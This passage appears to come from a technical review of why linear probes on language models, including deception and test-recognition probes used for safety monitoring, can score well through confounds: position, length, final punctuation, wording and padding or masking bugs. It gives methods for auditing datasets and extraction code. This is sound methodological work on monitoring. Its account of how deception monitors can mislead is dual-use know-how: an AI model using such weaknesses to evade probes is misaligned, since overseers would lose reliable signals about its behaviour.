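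Linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and less accurately in later ones. Accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large, an encoder, but much less in Pythia-6.9B, a decoder. On English text, probes identified inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every layer of every model. Probing a deeper layer may therefore make the identity of the word at the read token harder to exploit, but its grammatical form remains about as easy. If the deceptive examples are in the past tense and the honest ones in the present, a probe that reads the verb can pick up the tense at any depth.

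Linear accuracy could decline because the information becomes non-linear rather than weaker. Li and Subramani conclude that this happens, but they report conflicting results. They say in one place that a small non-linear network identified lemmas better than the linear probe in all six languages they studied, and in another that the linear probe was ahead by 0.2 to 0.5 in every language. The network had only 64 hidden units for thousands of lemmas, which may have limited its accuracy. It remains unclear from their study whether a non-linear probe can recover word identity from late layers.

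They also gave each word an arbitrary label and found that probes learned these labels about as well as the real lemmas. A probe can therefore learn to map a word's identity to almost any label, including one that occurs with the word only by coincidence in the dataset.

### Position in encoders

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small six-layer encoders that differed in how they encode position. One used learned position vectors, one used RoPE, and one added a learned bias to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. Linear probes then predicted each token's position in Wikipedia texts of 512 tokens. The table gives R², the share of the variance in position that the probe explained.

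| Position encoding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Distance bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

R² is easier to interpret as an error in tokens. Positions spread evenly over 512 tokens have a standard deviation of about 148, so the probe's typical error is

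148 × √(1 − R²)

An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 15 tokens, and an R² of 0.32 to about 122 tokens. Guessing the middle position every time gives an error of 148 tokens, so the best RoPE layer, at 122, is only modestly better.

The collapse in the last layer of the model with learned vectors seems to come from its training task, filling in masked words. Lequeu and colleagues also built encoders that keep position in a separate part of the hidden state. When the part of the model that predicts words could use the whole state, position became harder to read in the last layer, while the earlier layers hardly changed.

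Position also persists longer at some tokens than at others. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, estimated the number of words in a sentence from BERT's hidden states, averaged over tokens. The rounded estimate was correct for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. In the higher layers, the estimate relied mainly on the full stop and on the special token that ends the input. Plots of the hidden states showed that these tokens were still arranged by position in late layers, unlike "the" and "and". This is relevant to last-token probes, because most of them read a sentence-final token. However, BERT uses learned position vectors, so other models may behave differently.

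### Why decoders can differ from encoders

The low scores for RoPE encoders are consistent with the evidence that RoPE decoders represent absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues showed that a decoder's causal mask gives it information about absolute position. Encoders have no such mask, which is why Lequeu and colleagues chose them.

The causal mask is enough to make position recoverable, even in an untrained model. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a decoder with random, frozen weights and no position encoding, which received random vectors instead of text. A small non-linear probe could predict each vector's position, and was more accurate when the decoder had more layers. In the trained decoders without position encoding that Haviv and colleagues studied, position became readable within the first four layers.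 Much of this position information was lost in the final layers, as in Lequeu and colleagues' encoder with learned position vectors.

The R² of 0.32 describes what one small text encoder learned and is not an upper limit for RoPE. An encoder can recover absolute position by measuring distance from something fixed, such as the start of the text. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that image encoders with RoPE contain readable absolute position and derive it mainly from the edge of the image. The probes also differ. Haviv and colleagues used a non-linear network, while Lequeu and colleagues used a linear regression, which can miss position encoded in a non-linear form.

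In an encoder, text after the read token can also affect its state, so total length could matter even at a fixed position. Lequeu and colleagues probed only texts of 512 tokens, so their scores concern only position.

### Position and length in decoders

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured position in decoders with a list task. Each prompt assigned 20 objects to 20 boxes, and a linear probe at layer 15 had to say, from the hidden state at a box's label, which place in the list it occupied. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. They compared three models of 665 million parameters with the same training settings:

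| Model | Place in the list | Object in the box |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| RoPE in every layer, half of the layers limited to the last 128 tokens | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| RoPE only in the limited layers, no position encoding in the others | 82.7% | 99.4% |

The drop in the third model matters for current practice because newer models such as SmolLM3 and Command R7B also omit position encoding from some layers. Still, a linear probe on the third model found the right place more than four times out of five. The last column shows that the state at the box's label also identifies the object paired with it, so the probe has access to another word as well as to position.

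An item's place in a list is not quite the same as the token position where the probe reads. Items in a fixed template have similar lengths, so the tenth item always starts at about the same token, and the probe could be decoding either a count of items or a count of tokens. Either count would reveal that one class has longer lists, so the distinction matters little when the concern is a confound.

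In *LARFT*, a study of how well models follow instructions to write a given number of words, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses from its hidden states. At the last token of the response, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual length from about layer 2 onward. At the first token, before the rest of the response existed, the correlation was negligible in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10.

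If the prompt requests a length, a probe can succeed by decoding the request rather than the text's actual length. Comparing the first and last tokens helps to rule this out. The request was already in the prompt at the first token, yet a probe on shallow layers recovered almost nothing there. The probe's success in shallow layers at the last token therefore probably reflects how much text precedes it.

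### From available to used

A decoding study can establish that a confound is available to a probe. It cannot establish that a particular probe used it. As a simplification, suppose that the hidden state varies with a concept c, such as deception, along a direction u, and with length t along a direction v:

h = c·u + t·v + everything else

The score of a deception probe with weights w then contains the terms c(w·u) and t(w·v). An accurate length probe shows that something like v exists, but the deception probe uses length only if w·v is not zero, which depends on its own training data. If both classes have the same lengths, training does not systematically put weight on v, even if another probe can easily read length. If the lengths differ, the weight depends on how much they differ and how clearly deception itself separates the classes in the state.

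The closest thing to evidence about use is another experiment, in which Kunz and Kuhlmann varied the amount of training data. Their probes predicted the grammatical relation between two words, such as the one between a noun and its article. With up to 1,024 training examples, probes on BERT's layer 0, which contains no information about context, did better than probes on layer 6. With more examples, the layer 6 probes did better. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that probes learn simple cues first, and that a word like "the" is easiest to recognise at layer 0.

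Many safety probes train on a few hundred examples, within the range where word identity alone gave better predictions. The comparison is loose, because a deception probe learns only two labels and may need less data than a probe for many grammatical relations. The result also comes from comparing layers, so it does not show which cues the layer-6 probe used.

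## Evidence from padding: left, right and the wrong token

Researchers running a probing study assume that the probe received the hidden state they intended. When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, this depends on a few lines of code that handle the padding, and mistakes in those lines are common even in widely used software. Most of the evidence comes from bug reports and corrections, many of them in Transformers, the Hugging Face library for running open models. They show how the errors arise and how they change a model's output. None of them includes a measurement of the effect on a probe, so the consequences for probing must largely be inferred.

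Take again the batch that pairs "The old dog sleeps." with "Dogs bark.", in which the short prompt needs two pads:

```
column                 0      1      2      3       4

long prompt            The    old    dog    sleeps  .
short, padded right    Dogs   bark   .      pad     pad
short, padded left     pad    pad    Dogs   bark    .
```

The probe should read the full stop in both prompts. Three common rules for finding it all work for the long prompt, but they give different results for the short one:

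| Rule | Short prompt, padded right | Short prompt, padded left |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last column (index −1) | pad | full stop |
| Count the tokens that are not pads and subtract one | full stop | "Dogs" |
| Take the last column where the attention mask is 1 | full stop | full stop |

### Right padding and the last column

Researchers can easily combine right padding with index −1 by accident, because the library's tokenizers pad on the right by default. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* (ManasVardhan and raushan) changed the library's text-generation pipeline to switch to left padding automatically. A researcher who calls the model directly to record hidden states bypasses that pipeline and still gets right padding by default.

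The hidden state at a pad can contain information about the prompt. The pad in column 4 comes after the whole prompt, so it can attend to "Dogs bark." much as an extra word at the end could. A probe trained on such states may do fairly well, and the researcher would then see no sign of the mistake.

The states now also differ for reasons unrelated to the text. In each batch, the probe reads a full stop for the longest prompt and a pad for the others. If every batch pairs a deceptive prompt with a shorter honest one, a probe can separate the classes perfectly at layer 0 by telling full stops from pads.

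In larger batches only a few prompts are the longest, but the pads' states can still reflect length. In a RoPE model, the distance from the last column back to the last real token equals the number of pads. In GPT-2, if the software numbers positions by column, every prompt in the batch has the same position vector at the last column. That vector depends on the width of the batch, so it can identify the class if the researcher ran the two classes in separate batches.

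### Left padding and the token count

Write W for the width of the batch and T for the number of tokens in a prompt. With left padding, the prompt occupies columns W − T to W − 1. Code that counts the real tokens and subtracts one reads column T − 1, which is too early by exactly the number of pads. In the prompt's own numbering, the read position is

p_read = (T − 1) − (W − T) = 2T − W − 1

For the three-token prompt, the read position is 0, the position of "Dogs". A four-token prompt in the same batch would be read at position 2, and a five-token prompt at position 4. Each additional token in the prompt moves the read position by two.

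If the prompt fills no more than half of the row, the formula gives a negative number and the code reads a pad. This pad comes before the text, so under the causal mask its state contains no information about the prompt. The state at position 0 is just as uninformative in a model that starts every input with a BOS token, because it is always the same. A probe can learn from either kind of state only that the prompt was short for its batch.

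The counting rule was standard in the Transformers library for years. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) began as a correction for Gemma, a family of Google models, and grew to cover all the library's sequence classifiers. These classifiers apply a linear layer to the hidden state of one token, as a linear probe does, so the same mistake can occur in probing code.

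The BioGPT classifier kept the old rule until June 2026, longer than any other classifier in the library. According to the commit message reproduced by SemanticDiff, left padding also made its training loss wrong, so anyone who fine-tuned it with left padding was training it on the wrong tokens.

Using the attention mask to locate the token avoids both indexing errors. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the hidden states of original and altered inputs, takes the last position with a mask value of 1 for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. This finds the correct token whether the padding is on the left or the right, but it does not guarantee that the model computed the correct hidden state at that token.

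### A pad token that is also the end token

According to Hugging Face, GPT-2 has no padding token by default, and its beginning and end tokens are both token 50256. A post in the Hugging Face forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2* describes the usual workaround, padding with the end token. ManasVardhan and raushan report a similar overlap in Qwen3, where the padding token has the same number as another special token.

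Suppose the short prompt is now "Dogs bark" followed by a real end token:

```
column             0      1      2      3      4

tokens             Dogs   bark   end    end    end
attention mask     1      1      1      0      0
```

Code that identifies pads by their token number finds only two real tokens here, so it reads "bark" instead of the end token in column 2. Searching from the right for the first non-pad token also finds "bark". Only the attention mask shows that the end token in column 2 belongs to the prompt.

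This error does not require padding. The same code would read "bark" if the prompt ran alone. If every input finishes with an end token, the probe reads one token too early each time, which is a mistake but not a confound unless the endings differ between the classes.

For example, a model's response has an end token if the model finished it, but not if a length limit cut it off. If deceptive responses are longer and more often cut off, the probe will tend to read the last token of deceptive responses and the second-to-last token of honest ones.

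The same ambiguity affected the library's own checks. Before generating text, the library used to detect right padding by checking whether the last token was the padding token, which led to false warnings for Qwen3. ManasVardhan and raushan made it check the attention mask instead when one is available. If the user does not supply a mask, the library cannot infer one when the padding and end tokens are the same, according to a warning atharvganla quotes in *attention mask for mamba-370m-hf model*.

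### Position ids that count the padding

A probe can read the right token but get the wrong hidden state. For example, if GPT-2 numbers positions by column, including padding, then two padding tokens to the left of "Dogs bark." shift every token in the sentence by two positions, which changes their hidden states.

The developer who corrected this for text generation explains the change in *Batch generation with GPT2*. The library's `generate()` function now works out the ids from the attention mask. It adds up the mask from left to right and subtracts 1:

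```
attention mask     0      0      1      1      1
running total      0      0      1      2      3
minus 1           -1     -1      0      1      2
```

The attention mask hides the pad columns, so their values do not matter and the software can replace −1 with any valid position.

The correction applies only inside `generate()`. According to a later post in *Batch generation with GPT2*, GPT-2's own code does not compute position ids from the mask, so a plain forward pass gets them wrong under left padding. Researchers usually extract hidden states with a plain forward pass, so they may check the generated text, see nothing wrong, and then record states computed with shifted positions. A maintainer in the thread advised padding on the right for training and on the left for generation, or passing the position ids explicitly.

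Even a small shift in position can matter in GPT-2. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi tested only one prompt, "Hello, my dog is cute", with and without four pads on the left. Although the mask was correct, the padding changed the continuation from a sensible sentence about a puppy to the word "hello" repeated ten times. The forum reply attributed this to the position ids. A shift of four places seems too small for such a large effect, and losing position 0, where GPT-2 normally has an attention sink, may have done more damage than the shift itself.

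In a RoPE model, such a shift changes the output only through rounding. *GPT Neox rotary embedding does not work with padding left*, a bug report about a RoPE model, describes logits that changed with left padding, and changed more in bfloat16. One example used 256 pads, which a developer in the discussion considered normal for a server, since it may batch a conversation of more than 1,000 tokens with a new one of about 40.

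The report describes the differences in the logits as small but their effect on generation as huge. A probe that reads the prompt is likely to be less sensitive than generation. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared their sensitivity to another source of rounding error, a change in batch size. In bfloat16, this changed the model's next token for 2.1% of prompts but the probe's classification for only 0.14%. The model picks the token with the highest of about 100,000 scores, and the top two are often nearly equal, whereas most inputs are not close to a probe's decision boundary.

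### Pads without an attention mask

If the attention mask is missing, the model treats the pads as text. In a decoder, this does not affect the real tokens under right padding, because the causal mask hides everything after them, but under left padding every real token can attend to the pads.

Consider an attention head that spreads its attention evenly. At the full stop of the short prompt, it should give each of the three tokens a weight of 1/3. With two unmasked pads, it gives each of the five columns 1/5, so 40% of its attention goes to the pads. In general, the head's output at the last token is

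(T/W) × (average over the real tokens) + ((W − T)/W) × (average over the pads)

In the first layer of a RoPE model, all pads have the same embedding, so the average over the pads is a fixed vector. This vector has weight 1 − T/W in the output, where T is the prompt's length and W is the batch's width. If all batches have the same width, this weight is a linear function of the prompt's length, which a linear probe can easily use.

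Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, measured how far unmasked pads move hidden states. They put up to 128 pads in front of each prompt and deliberately marked them as real tokens, to imitate a masking error. They tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and compared the activations with and without k pads by their cosine similarity, averaged over 128 prompts and all L layers:

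δ(k) = average over prompts of (1/L) Σ_l cos(x^l, x^l_(k))

Here x^l is the activation at layer l without pads, and x^l_(k) is the activation with k pads. The similarity between them fell most for the two Llama-2 models and two small Qwen models (1.8 and 1.5 billion parameters). It fell less for the newer Llama models, which suggests that the damage from a missing mask depends strongly on the model.

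Himelstein and colleagues also checked whether harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. They used the silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from the other. The score dropped slightly in most models but had no clear relationship with the number of pads. The Gemma models were the most resilient.

This result is only partly reassuring. Harmful and harmless prompts received the same number of pads, so the padding could blur a difference between the groups but not create one. If harmful prompts had received more pads than harmless ones, the drift measured by the cosine similarities could have been enough to separate the groups.

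Some software fails when it does apply the mask, but a researcher would notice this failure, unlike most of the others. *Left padded transformer input with causal mask*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, describes a model that returned NaN ("not a number") for every prompt with left padding. The likely cause is the pad in column 0. The causal mask hides every later column from it, and the padding mask hides column 0 itself, so all its attention scores are minus infinity and the softmax divides zero by zero. The NaN then spreads to other positions, because NaN multiplied by an attention weight of zero is still NaN.

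### When a padding error becomes a confound

The number of pads in a row is

n = W − T

An error that depends on n only adds noise if n is unrelated to the label. This happens when the classes have the same distribution of lengths and the researcher shuffles them together before forming batches. The probe's score will then probably be too low, because the error corrupts some of its inputs at random.

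If the prompts in one class are longer, the number of pad tokens, n, correlates with the label, and a padding error can raise the probe's score. Padding every prompt to the same width does not help, because n is then that width minus the prompt's length. The hidden state already reflects length in other ways, but a padding error can make that information much easier for the probe to read, for example by replacing a full stop with a pad token at the probed position.

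Extracting the classes separately is riskier because it can create a difference in padding even when the lengths hardly differ. Suppose four deceptive prompts have 3, 3, 3 and 5 tokens and four honest prompts have 3 tokens each. Counting ties as half, token count has an AUROC of 10/16, or 0.63. If each class forms its own batch, the deceptive prompts are padded to five tokens and have 2, 2, 2 and 0 pads, while the honest prompts have none. The number of pads then has an AUROC of 14/16, or 0.88, because the one long prompt adds padding to the other three deceptive prompts, which distinguishes them from honest prompts of the same length.

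A held-out test set will not reveal this confound if the researcher extracted its activations in the same way, because the number of pads predicts the label there too. The probe may fail only in use, when prompts arrive one at a time or in batches unrelated to their class.

The way software forms batches can also hide a masking error. normster (2023), in *Add support for left padding and masking in forward() and generate()*, tested Pythia-1.4b, a RoPE model, on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short text. With left padding and randomly formed batches, the model scored 52.1% with an attention mask and 43.4% without one. When the evaluation software grouped prompts of similar length, as it does by default, the mask made no difference because there were few pads. A probing pipeline with a masking error could therefore work when inputs are sorted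 by length and fail when they are shuffled.

### State-space and hybrid models

Some newer models replace all or most of their attention layers with layers that process the text recurrently. In a state-space model such as Mamba, each layer keeps a running state s and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

where x_t is the layer's input at token t, and A_t and B_t determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the input to add. There are no attention scores to mask. With left padding, the two pads would update the running state before "Dogs" arrived. The software therefore sets x_t to zero for pads, so that a running state that starts at zero is still zero when the text begins.

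According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library masks hidden states at pads in two places for Mamba-2, this masking is mostly tested with left padding, and right padding lets noise from the pads carry forward. This warning probably concerns text generation, which continues from the running state after the last pad. Right padding should not affect the hidden state at the last real token, because the model computes that state before it reaches the pads. Mamba-2 also has no position embeddings, so wrong position ids cannot affect it.

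Unmasked pads seem to affect Mamba less than Pythia. In normster's test with random batches, Mamba-1.4b's HellaSwag accuracy was about 59% both with and without masking. But on a question-answering dataset, leaving out the mask lowered the scores of a few Mamba models by a couple of percentage points. Mamba may be less affected because its running state gradually loses information about old inputs. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a model can give similar answers even when its hidden states differ.

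In *Mamba2-7B / modeling_mamba2.py*, a code file for one Mamba-2 model, the function that zeroes the pads does so only if the batch has more than one row. This is usually harmless, because a prompt run alone usually has no padding. But if a researcher pads 1,001 prompts on the left to a fixed width and runs them in batches of eight, the last batch has only one row, and the model processes its padding as text.

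Hybrid models need both kinds of masking. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet layers, for every full-attention layer, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* page. In MindStudio's *Qwen3.5 Simulation Support Design Document*, the first operation listed for a Gated DeltaNet layer applies the padding mask to the hidden states. Custom extraction code that skips this step would let padding affect three quarters of the layers, even if the attention layers handled it correctly.

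Recurrent layers can also amplify rounding differences. According to the commit message for *Add jamba*, developers loosened the tolerance of the Transformers library's left-padding test for this reason when they added Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. A tolerance that suits an attention-only model may therefore be too strict for a hybrid.

### A failure at particular widths

Even when the masks and position ids are correct, there can be a fault deeper in the software. *Bug Report*, by atbolsh, describes one in Gemma 4, which accepts images and audio as well as text. In the test, atbolsh ran a 282-token prompt that included an image with 13 different amounts of left padding, and compared the next-token logits with those for the unpadded prompt.

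For 12 of the padding amounts, the largest difference was between 0.4 and 0.7, which is ordinary for bfloat16. With seven pads, the largest difference was 40, and the model's top prediction changed from "I" or "The" to a special audio token. atbolsh later found that the fault occurred only when the total width was one more than a multiple of 32, as 289 is. Google staff reproduced the fault.

The fault did not affect text-only prompts, so it is not a problem for most probing studies. In studies that use images, its effect depends on how the batches are formed. If widths vary at random, the fault affects about one batch in 32, which adds noise. With a fixed width of 257, it would corrupt every prompt with padding but should not affect a prompt that filled the whole row, so the probe could tell the longest prompts from all the others.

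### Comparing a batch with single prompts

A direct way to find these errors is to compare each prompt's hidden state in a batch with its state when it runs alone. The reference should come from a single, unpadded prompt, read at column T − 1, with T taken directly from the length of the tokenizer's output. The researcher then runs the same prompts through the actual extraction code in mixed batches, once with right padding and once with left padding, and calculates

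d = ‖h_batch − h_alone‖ / ‖h_alone‖

at every layer. Before looking at d, it is worth checking that the read token and its position id are the same in both runs.

The reference must not rely on the extraction code to find its token. If that code mistakes a real end token for a pad, it can read the same wrong token in both runs, and d will be zero. With an independent reference, an attention-only decoder in float32 should give these results for prompts shorter than the batch:

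| Error | Right padding | Left padding |
|---|---|---|
| Code reads the last column | differs | matches |
| Code counts non-pad tokens and subtracts one | matches | differs |
| Code mistakes a final end token for a pad | differs | differs |
| Position ids count the pads, GPT-2 | matches | differs |
| Position ids count the pads, RoPE | matches | matches, apart from rounding |
| No attention mask | matches | differs |

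The table also shows why right padding is safer for extraction from a decoder, provided that the index comes from the attention mask. With right padding, the pads come after everything the probe reads. Left padding is necessary for generating text in batches, but probing a prompt does not require generation.

The comparison needs a tolerance because a model rarely gives exactly the same numbers in different batches. Optimox, a GitHub user, ran a Llama 3 model on 256 tokens and then on the same tokens with one more at the end. The causal mask should prevent the extra token from affecting the others, yet as few as 2.4% of the output values were exactly equal. The reply on GitHub was that exact comparison is not a good check. A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why do the value of logits change* found that, even without padding, the logits for a prompt changed when the batch contained extra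 copies of it. The difference disappeared in float32.

Khatri's measurements suggest how large the tolerance should be. He compared hidden states at the last prompt token across batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, left-padding to 128 tokens each time. The table gives the median of the same relative distance d between hidden states at two batch sizes.

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
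| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.010 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.005 | not usable | 0.0000005 |

In float32, a tolerance of 0.0001 would be about 200 times the median for Gemma and still small enough to reveal most real errors. In bfloat16, rounding alone can produce a distance of 0.01, which could hide a minor masking or position error, so it is better to run the test in float32 even if the study uses bfloat16. Khatri kept the padding the same, so his figures cover only the effect of batch size. If a model is too large for float32, batching a prompt with copies of itself estimates the rounding error without padding, and the distances for padded prompts should be similar.

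Reading the wrong token is easy to detect in either format. Khatri found that early hidden states mostly reflect the current token. After the third layer, the distance between the hidden states of two runs was about 1 when they were processing different tokens, while rounding produced a distance of about 0.003. A cut-off of 0.1 identified the runs with different tokens almost as well as checking the tokens themselves.

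It also helps to plot d against the number of pads, because errors in the mask or the position ids should usually grow with padding, whereas Khatri found that rounding error was almost unrelated to text length. Rounding error also had little effect on his probes. Across all changes of batch size and number format, accuracy at the last prompt token changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and the verdicts that changed favoured neither class. Rounding is therefore unlikely to be a confound in the way a padding error can be.

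The test should cover many batch widths, since a single one would probably have missed the Gemma 4 fault. It should also use the same batch sizes as the study, including a final batch of one, because some code, like Mamba-2's, handles a batch of one differently. For a dataset of a few hundred prompts, running each prompt alone, without padding, may be simpler. That avoids every error described here except mistaking a real end token for a pad.

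## Evidence from dataset audits: what the last token, the wording and the length already predict

A confound can raise a probe's score only if it predicts the label in the dataset, which researchers can check without running a language model. They train a classifier on the suspected confound alone, such as the final token or the token count, and compare its score with the probe's. If the classifier scores at chance, the confound by itself did not help the probe. If it scores almost as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model represents the intended concept.

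*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison a condition for interpreting a probe. The probe has to beat both a constant guess of the commonest class and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. The margin is

h_adds = accuracy of the probe at its best layer − accuracy of the strongest baseline

The text features include length in characters, word count and whether the prompt ends in a question mark. A probe can beat the baseline by a small margin by chance, since its score is the best from many layers and the baseline's is the best from only a few classifiers.

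### How much the final token can predict

Write P(v | +) for the share of positive examples that end in token v, and P(v | −) for the share of negative examples. A classifier that sees only the final token does best by guessing the class in which that token is more common. With two classes of equal size, its accuracy is

accuracy = ½ Σ_v max( P(v | +), P(v | −) )

The ½ is there because each class makes up half of the examples. The result is 50% when both classes have the same final tokens in the same proportions, and 100% when they share no final tokens.

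The frequencies in this example are invented:

| Final token | Deceptive texts | Honest texts | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Newline | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Question mark | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The larger shares add up to 1.40, so the best accuracy is half that, 70%. The classifier reaches it by predicting "deceptive" after a full stop or a question mark and "honest" after the other two tokens. Ranking the tokens by how strongly they favour the deceptive class gives an AUROC of 0.72. A probe at layer 0 of a RoPE model has only the token's identity as input, so it can beat these figures only by chance.

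The formula overstates the confound if the researcher estimates the frequencies from a few hundred texts and applies them to the same texts. In the extreme case where every text ends in a different token, each token occurs in only one class and the formula gives 100%, although the frequencies would be useless for a new text. It is safer to choose the guesses on the training set and count the correct ones on the test set. The audit should also use the model's own tokenizer, which may treat a full stop and the quotation mark after it as a single token.

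### Full stops in AI writing

While testing sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few features out of a large learned set, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the ChatGPT texts in their dataset often ended in a full stop. One feature, read at the last token, separated AI from human texts with an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o described this feature as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then compared the final tokens directly and found that the human texts more often ended in a space.

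An ordinary logistic regression probe showed the same reliance on punctuation. On 2.8 million tokens of general text, most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation, such as a full stop next to a quotation mark. The exceptions included the BOS token, which ranked first, and the letter "Q". This test goes beyond a dataset audit because it examines what the probe responds to, not just what the dataset would allow. It is not conclusive, because the probe was trained only on final tokens but was scoring tokens from the middle of texts.

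The punctuation feature probably does not account for all of the probe's 0.975 score on the original task. The 0.82 score also does not measure final-token identity alone, because the feature comes from layer 20, where the hidden state also reflects the earlier text.

The same search found a feature that had an AUC of 1.000 at telling short texts from long ones and about 0.99 on three tasks of recognising a news article's topic. Kantamneni and colleagues list all four tasks as classified by length. If the articles came from a shared pool, a single number could separate at most two topics from all the others, the one with the highest values and the one with the lowest. Success on three suggests that the lengths differed because of how the examples were assembled, not because some topics need longer articles.

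Formatting anywhere in a text, not only at the end, can reveal that it is AI-generated. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports an audit using four features: the rates of newlines, runs of whitespace, curly quotation marks and em dashes. These features alone reached an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997 on three datasets of text from the preprint server arXiv. On two collections of abstracts, they were barely better than chance, at 0.52 to 0.55, but word frequencies separated the classes almost perfectly because the average word length differed. The formatting differences come from how the texts were collected and processed, and normalising the text removes them. The difference in word length is stylistic, and a detector of AI writing might legitimately use it.

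### Recognising a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, audited a dataset that researchers use to study whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. The usual probe for this is a difference of means:

w = (mean state on prompts that announce a test) − (mean state on prompts that announce ordinary use)

Researchers then apply w, without further training, to a separate scoring set. Their published score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so a score of 0.19 means an AUROC of 0.69 or, with the sign reversed, 0.31.

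The scoring set has 400 prompts. The "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier on counts of 725 words and got an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.515 after shuffling the labels. The most predictive words were "choice", "would" and "say" for tests, and "write", "message" and "me" for deployment. Length alone scored 0.595, so an audit of length alone would have found little wrong. A second dataset, used to study refusal, contains harmful and harmless instructions. On that dataset, word counts again scored 0.993 and length scored 0.799.

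Noël does not conclude that counting words beats the probe, because the word classifier, unlike w, was trained on labels from the scoring set. But a shortcut can still raise w's score without that training, since any direction that happens to correlate with the multiple-choice format will separate the classes.

To see how well a meaningless direction does, Noël scrambled the directions in a study by Manek (2026). Manek had built them from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two versions of question i, the scrambled direction is

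w(s) = (1/204) Σ_i s_i (a_i − b_i)

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores on average. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, and the scrambled directions averaged 0.148 in one format and 0.206 in the other. For the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was lower than the scrambled average in both formats.

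A random direction can do this well because the two classes lie so far apart. Let δ be the vector between the class means, Σ the covariance matrix of the states within a class, and d the number of entries in a state. Along a random direction of length 1, the expected squared gap between the class means is |δ|²/d. The expected variance within a class is tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the ratio of the two, d cancels:

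squared gap / variance ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

If the overall separation is large, a random direction therefore achieves some separation, however many dimensions the state has. Noël uses this ratio to predict an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed figure was 0.599. Choosing the best layer and ignoring the sign raises the score further. Noël treats the calculation as an order-of-magnitude explanation, because the ratio varied about eightfold between models while the observed AUROC hardly changed.

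The published directions may still contain some information about testing. The published score is at least two standard deviations above the scrambled average for one of the four models in the first prompt format, and for two others in the second.

Reproducing such scores also depends on details that papers often omit. Noël wrote 12 versions of the extraction code, all consistent with the published description. They differed in whether they dropped BOS and whitespace-only tokens, whether they truncated prompts, how they encoded newlines and which layers they included. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor and roughly ten times as much as the differences between models. At one point in the project, Windows-style line endings left in a data file changed the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

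Most of Noël's activations are averages over the whole prompt, excluding the BOS and whitespace tokens, rather than last-token states. The word-count and length figures come from the text alone, so they also apply to last-token probes, but the results for scrambled directions may not carry over.

Noël did check the last token in another experiment, which varied how prompts announce a test or ordinary use. Six introductions of each kind gave 36 pairs, all wrapped around identical tasks. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. The directions themselves differed as well:

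| Cosine similarity between two directions | Average over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Same introductions, different tasks | 0.9995 | 0.9835 |
| Different introductions | 0.3749 | 0.3520 |

Reading only the last token therefore did not make the direction less dependent on the wording of the introductions.

### Wording and length in other datasets

Safety datasets often combine texts from different sources, so their wording is likely to predict the label. In *False Sense of Security*, the study of malicious requests that Tsatsos cites, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) paired collections of malicious prompts with ordinary instructions or questions. Their last-token probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and more than 95% accurate for most pairs of datasets.

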